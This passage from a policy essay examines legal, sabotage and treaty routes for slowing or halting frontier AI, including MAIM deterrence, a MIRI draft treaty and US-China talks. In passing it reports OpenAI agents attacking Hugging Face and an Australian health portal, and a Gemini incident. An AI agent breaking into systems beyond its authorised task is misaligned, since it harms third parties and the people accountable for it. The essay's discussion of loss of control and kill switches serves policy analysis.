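because the new model would have done those w days of work in w/s days. If s is 2, a wait of 60 to 90 days costs 30 to 45 days. A six-month lead, about 180 days, could then absorb four to six such waits, even if export limits did nothing to widen it. Nobody knows s, and the cost rises towards the full 60 to 90 days as models become better at research.

Anthropic plans to try a much shorter wait of 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop altogether, finds this absurdly inadequate. He supposes that self-improvement, once under way, might need only six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Anthropic's waits would then total 84 days. The waits that Amodei wants the law to require would total 12 to 18 months, which might be long enough for safety research to produce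 something useful.

OpenAI is more concerned with coordination among developers. A company that slows down can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same, and loses customers if they aren't. Shared standards would reduce that risk. In August more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed a statement asking the federal government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to the op-ed on Lieu's website. The companies may also need the government's help because an agreement among competitors to slow their work could violate antitrust law.

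A domestic agreement would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so in his September essay Amodei also proposed coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls. China would be hard to persuade, because the US would be asking it to cooperate while trying to hold back its AI industry.

### Existing law and a training run

Neither export law nor the Defense Production Act fits well when an American company is training a dangerous model in its own American data centre with American staff.

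The President's emergency economic powers look more promising. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, he can declare a national emergency and then forbid dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A foreign shareholder or lender might supply that interest. The threat must also come wholly or substantially from abroad. A president might meet that test by pointing to Chinese plans to steal the model, but if the real danger were the model itself, the threat would come from within the United States.

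Courts have also resisted broad uses of this law. It doesn't allow the President to regulate exchanges of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the law doesn't authorise tariffs. Judges who read it that narrowly would probably be reluctant to rule that it lets the President control domestic research.

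Clayton has said that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI's harms. Regulators have used consumer law to get AI models deleted. In 2021 the photo-app company Everalbum settled an FTC complaint by agreeing to delete facial-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures. The FTC alleged that the company had misled those customers. A developer that openly trains a dangerous model hasn't misled anyone, so the agency would need a new theory of harm. Product liability mainly compensates people after they have been hurt.

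Criminal law has a similar limitation. The op-ed on Lieu's website points out that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. But the federal hacking statute generally requires intent, and OpenAI did not intend for its agents to attack Hugging Face. Even a conviction would punish only the break-in, and the company could still train its next model.

Any order would also face constitutional objections. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. An order to stop a computer process may therefore be easier to defend than a ban on publishing the method. They expect courts to accept a licensing system for training and release if companies have a fair way to challenge decisions.

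In their view, the greater obstacle is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. No statute clearly permits any agency to license AI training. A president who acted without such a statute would face the precedent set by the ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

A legally doubtful order might still work for a while, as the June order did. But a company that had spent billions of dollars on a training run would have more reason to challenge it in court, and if it quickly won an injunction, it could resume training from the last saved copy of the weights.

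### Proposals for a power to block training

A law that controlled AI from the start of training would have precedents. Mark and Scher cite nuclear power, where a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it, and medicines, which go through several stages of testing and review before sale. An AI law on the nuclear model would require approval before training and again before release.

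OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) supported a much weaker measure, mandatory federal tests of the most capable models before public release. The Commerce Department's testing centre would recommend safeguards but would not "approve or block deployments". If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The tests would help the government detect dangerous abilities but would not let it act on them.

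By 30 November OpenAI's leaders wanted firmer limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

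perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to a word that actually came next, and n is the number of words. If a model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words, so lower scores are better.

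Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists objections to OpenAI's plan to limit how far AI can surpass people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's scores because the company calculates them on internal code. The plan relies on agreement among developers, gives governments no specific role, and doesn't say what would happen to a company that broke a limit.

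Several bills in Congress would give the government more information or more control over finished models. The op-ed on Lieu's website describes three from the House:

- The FRONTIER Act would create national rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for the largest developers.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models in an emergency.
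- The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious.

The reporting bill would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI went public the day after it traced the attack to its own agents. The bill might have forced Google to report sooner, depending on when Google learned what Gemini had done. The kill-switch bill would speed up a shutdown once someone decided on one, but in July OpenAI could already switch off its agents and didn't know they were attacking anyone.

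A September draft bill from Senate negotiators would have let the federal government block unsafe AI models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic's position has shifted. In June, Amodei said the government should be able to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). But under a confidential draft bill from the company, which leaked in October, officials could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Safety campaigners said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a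 safety backlash*, 2026).

Amodei's outline of 30 November comes closest to giving the government control over training while letting development continue. Developers would have to assess the risks of training models, using them internally and releasing them. Government agencies or testers they license would run mandatory tests, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The government could block "the training or deployment" of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. States could set stricter rules, and companies that followed the law would still be liable for harm.

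How useful this power was would depend on the thresholds. A capability threshold can't reliably stop a run before it begins, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Officials would have to test the model repeatedly during training and be ready to interrupt the run, or forbid the next run based on the last model's results. Either approach would require far more staff and computing power than the Commerce Department's testing centre has.

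Only one of these proposals would impose a domestic halt. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar answered Amodei's essay by writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Enforcing such a ban would also require identifying the forbidden system before anyone finishes building it, probably with a compute limit that would have to keep falling.

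### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act already applies to frontier models, including American ones sold in Europe. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a large training run before it ends, which no US federal law guarantees.

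The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers depend on access to the European market. The act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into use, and it gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run. A company could finish a model that Europe considered too dangerous and sell it elsewhere. The act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not restrain a European government that wanted such a system for its own armed forces.

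## Stopping another country's programme by sabotage, attack or treaty

The US government cannot stop a Chinese AI company by acting against American ones, and the Chinese government has the same problem in reverse. A government that wants to end a programme abroad has to sabotage it, attack it or persuade the other country to give it up. Israel, sometimes with the United States, has used sabotage and bombing against nuclear programmes since 1981. Those attempts are the best available evidence of what force might do to an AI programme.

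### The raid on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq. The reactor had not yet started running, but Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the raid.

Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in a 2011 study that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid and started one in response. Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead it. By one estimate, the nuclear workforce grew from about 400 people to 7,000 over the next decade. Iraqi scientists turned from plutonium to enriching uranium, which they could do without French technicians watching.

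As defenders of the raid point out, Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and enrichment was a slow route for Iraq. But Osirak would have been an awkward place to make plutonium secretly, with foreigners working there and inspectors visiting. The raid closed a route that outsiders could watch, and it seems to have strengthened Saddam's wish for a bomb.

It also left Iraq's enemies knowing less about its nuclear programme. When the American-led coalition began bombing in January 1991, its target list contained two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than twenty. The inspectors could dismantle the programme because Iraq had lost a war and had to let them in.

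Israel had a better result in Syria, where it bombed a reactor in 2007. As far as anyone knows, Syria never tried to replace it. North Korea had helped to build that reactor, and Syria had few nuclear scientists of its own to start again with.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. The United States and Israel reportedly made it, though neither has admitted it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the worm broke about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010.

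American officials told David Sanger of The New York Times that the operation had set Iran back 18 months to two years. The broken machines alone can't explain a delay that long. A plant that loses one-ninth of its centrifuges needs an eighth more time to produce the same amount, which adds about six and a half weeks to a year's work. The rest of the delay would have to come from the time Iranian engineers lost looking for the cause. Some analysts doubt that there was much delay. Iran replaced the broken machines, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

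The sabotage avoided a war, and nobody is known to have died. But security researchers identified the worm in June 2010, after which Iran knew what to look for.

### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with its heaviest conventional bombs. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. In an early assessment that was leaked, US military intelligence estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated the delay at about two years.

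Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the latest IAEA assessment, from 13 November 2026. The twelve-day bombing campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, except possibly a new one at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have still not seen it. Diplomats think it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets, but the agency doesn't know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

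The agency has also lost track of the uranium. It estimated that on the day the bombing started Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The agency can no longer establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60%, that stock holds

440.9 × 0.6 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

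or more than ten times the 25 kg that inspectors treat as roughly a bomb's worth. Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, said in March that he believed a significant amount of it was in the Isfahan tunnels, The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog increasingly concerned about Iran enrichment plant, report says* (2026) notes.

The United States and Israel fought another war with Iran in 2026, and inspectors still haven't returned to the sites bombed in 2025. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran has shut inspectors out of almost every declared nuclear site except the power station at Bushehr. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes.

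The bombing wrecked Iran's main plants, which Stuxnet couldn't do. Iran may be years from rebuilding them. But it may also have the uranium, a plant nobody has inspected and a stronger reason to want a bomb. Outsiders are much less able to tell what Iran is doing than they were on 12 June 2025.

### What an attacker or inspector can see

The Isfahan plant shows how hard it can be to find a centrifuge hall. A few thousand centrifuges fit in a tunnel and draw perhaps a megawatt. An attacker would have little trouble finding a large data centre, which can need over a hundred times as much power, along with power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

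It is harder to tell what the data centre is doing, because the same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next. An inspector can swab a centrifuge hall and learn from a few particles how far the operator has enriched uranium there. Chips leave no such residue, so the inspector needs access to the machines while they are working, or to records that the operator can't fake.

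An algorithm is even harder to observe. It may be an idea for getting more out of the same chips, and it can fit in a short document or a researcher's head. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay by Leahy and Alfour for the campaign group ControlAI, illustrates how much such ideas matter with an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI's GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and an equivalent model now costs about $73. The cost fell 589-fold in about seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, though cheaper computing accounts for part of the fall.

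| | Centrifuge hall | Data centre | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible from outside | Little, if it is underground | Buildings, power supply, cooling | Nothing |
| What an inspector can check | Quantity and enrichment of uranium | Number of chips and, with close access, their use | Researchers' work, through interviews and informants |
| What a bomb destroys | Centrifuges | Chips, power and cooling | Nothing |
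| What may survive | Uranium and know-how | Copies of the weights and know-how | All of it |

A large AI programme is easier to find than a secret enrichment plant and at least as easy to bomb. But an attack on an AI programme could leave its owner with something more useful, because the owner could immediately use any surviving copy of the model's weights.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that the threat of sabotage could hold back every major power at once. Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

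*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if one country races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals have a reason to disable the project before it finishes. The country could lose control of the system, which would endanger every other country, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate them. The country should foresee that response and not start. The paper argues that this is already roughly the situation between the United States and China, and that deterrence requires both sides to recognise it but not to sign a treaty.

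Their argument works only if states notice a rival's bid for dominance, are able to disable it, and convince the rival that they would. The rival must also prefer holding back to taking the risk. Critics have disputed each of these conditions.

Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that states would notice a rival's progress towards superintelligence, because AI companies are poor at keeping secrets. They suggest that spying on most of these companies would take only an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in August 2025 that such progress is much harder to observe than they allow. Spies could count chips and miss an advance in algorithms, or a state could mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and attack it. In July 2026 OpenAI needed about a week to connect its own agents with the attack on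 Hugging Face, which supports Arnold's objection.

The paper argues that states shouldn't rely on spying alone and could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Eventually an AI inspector might examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility was creating a dangerous new model, so that neither side had to reveal its secrets. The paper calls this speculative.

Their case that a state could do damage is stronger. They list possible attacks in order of severity, starting with espionage and then covert tampering, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable even without sabotage, so the victim might blame a disappointing model on bad luck. Next come open cyberattacks on power or cooling, then missiles, and finally wider hostilities. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise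 the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

Data centres have since proved vulnerable in war. In March 2026, Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. The attacks disrupted power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. A great power's missiles could certainly do the same. But Iran was already at war when it launched these strikes, so they are weak evidence of whether a country at peace would risk such an attack.

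Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. One difficulty is that the damage may not last, because a developer with copies of the weights in several places can resume an interrupted run as soon as it finds enough chips elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues reply in effect that a rival could keep attacking, including while the data centres are being built. That may be right, but a campaign lasting years would be hard to keep secret or limited.

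This makes it harder for a threat of sabotage to be believed. A government gains from sabotage only if

s × p × L > R

where s is the chance that the sabotage works, p the chance that the rival's project would otherwise bring disaster, L the loss in that case and R the expected cost of retaliation. If sabotage works half the time and officials put the chance of disaster at 10%, the loss has to be more than 20 times the cost of retaliation. Against Iraq, Syria or Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons, Israel could expect R to be tolerable. Between the United States and China it might include nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

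RAND analysts were among those who doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction threatens revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a country to strike first at something that hasn't yet hurt it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends using cyberattacks before missiles, putting data centres far from cities and agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. It also calls for each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge. But while a country can prove that it has missiles without making them useless, a hacker who reveals a way into a rival's data centre gives the rival a chance to close it.

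Even if the threat is believable, the rival has to know what would trigger it. The paper is most concerned with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt, has argued that deterrence needs clearer limits, set early enough to leave time to act. Companies hand over research to AI gradually, so there may be no day when a foreign government could say the line had been crossed. Hendrycks and colleagues would use inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, but the two governments would still have to agree on the difference.

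The paper also raises a problem for its own theory, warning that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Officials willing to take that risk might also bet that a rival's sabotage would fail.

American companies have openly pursued superintelligence since the paper appeared, and no government is known to have sabotaged their training runs. China may think the companies aren't close enough to superintelligence, or it may be unwilling to act. In any case, MAIM would stop only bids for dominance, leaving other AI development alone, and it isn't meant to last for decades.

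### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The alternative is for the two countries to agree to stop. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a treaty to do this. It would start with the United States and China, which would form an executive council and press other countries to join. Its limits depend on the compute used in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
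| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could lawfully retrain DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could still use existing models.

To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and keep any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could therefore stay unmonitored. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, their owner could break the approval rule by reaching 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP.

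Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they weaken export limits on chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. They also cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals almost two years of progress at that rate.

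The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. The authors say they dislike this but see no way round it. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough for governments to keep track of through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods in the smaller training runs that remained legal.

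Under such a treaty, the United States would have to give up its lead, stop its companies' main line of work and let foreign inspectors see how its data centres were used. It would also have to restrict research that the First Amendment may protect. China would have to stop too, since its largest training runs have used about 20 times the permitted maximum. It would have to reveal where its chips were, including the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably brought in, and accept checks by American intelligence agencies.

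The United States and Russia once accepted similarly intrusive checks on their nuclear missiles. Under the START I treaty, as Wasil and colleagues describe, each side's inspectors were permanently stationed at some of the other's factories and examined every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. They could also visit suspicious sites at short notice. This is good evidence that rivals can inspect each other, but counting missiles is easier than interpreting a training run, and neither country was giving up its whole arsenal. The arrangement also proved fragile. Russia stopped inspections under the successor treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine.

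Scher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their proposed treaty. Nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so their limits may be too high or needlessly low. A country that left the treaty could train a powerful model quickly because its chips would still exist, and a secret state project might escape detection. A new way of building AI might need so little compute that counting chips would be pointless. Above all, they write that the political will doesn't exist, and they propose starting with smaller steps to build trust.

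Hendrycks and colleagues think such a treaty would fail because militaries want the abilities it would ban. They were considering a voluntary moratorium without verification, and Scher's group has answered the verification problem in detail. The group's only answer to military demand is the hope that leaders who understood the danger of extinction would change their minds.

To reduce the fear of going first, Leahy and Alfour suggest that countries sign up in advance to limits that would take effect only once enough others had joined. The United States would then not have to pause alone, provided China agreed on how many countries were enough and how to check that they were complying.

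The options of force and agreement partly overlap. Scher's treaty would allow its members to disrupt a project directly if sanctions failed, and Leahy and Alfour say that countries have a right to defend themselves against another that pursues superintelligence. MAIM relies on inspections to keep sabotage from escalating. A treaty has an important advantage over bombing without one because it puts inspectors in the country before anything goes wrong.

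### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun talks on AI, though the talks cover much less than a halt to development. President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep the most powerful models from non-state groups, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session in September as part of trade talks.

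At a summit in Washington later that month, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* gives China's account). The channel might cover an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were bad enough to pass on.

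The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said in November he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. That could be useful groundwork for a treaty, because governments won't agree on when to stop a model unless they agree on how to measure it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department issued its new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. Xi said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said afterwards the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.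 He added that this had nothing to do with the competition between them, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military understanding doesn't appear in any written statement from the meeting. The understanding governs only how the two armies use AI, so both could keep to it and still develop the technology. Trump said during the same trip that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle AI.

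Three days after the Shenzhen meeting, Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM paper, published an essay warning that people could hardly stay in control of a superintelligence a thousand times as capable as they were. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that current relations between the two governments would allow.
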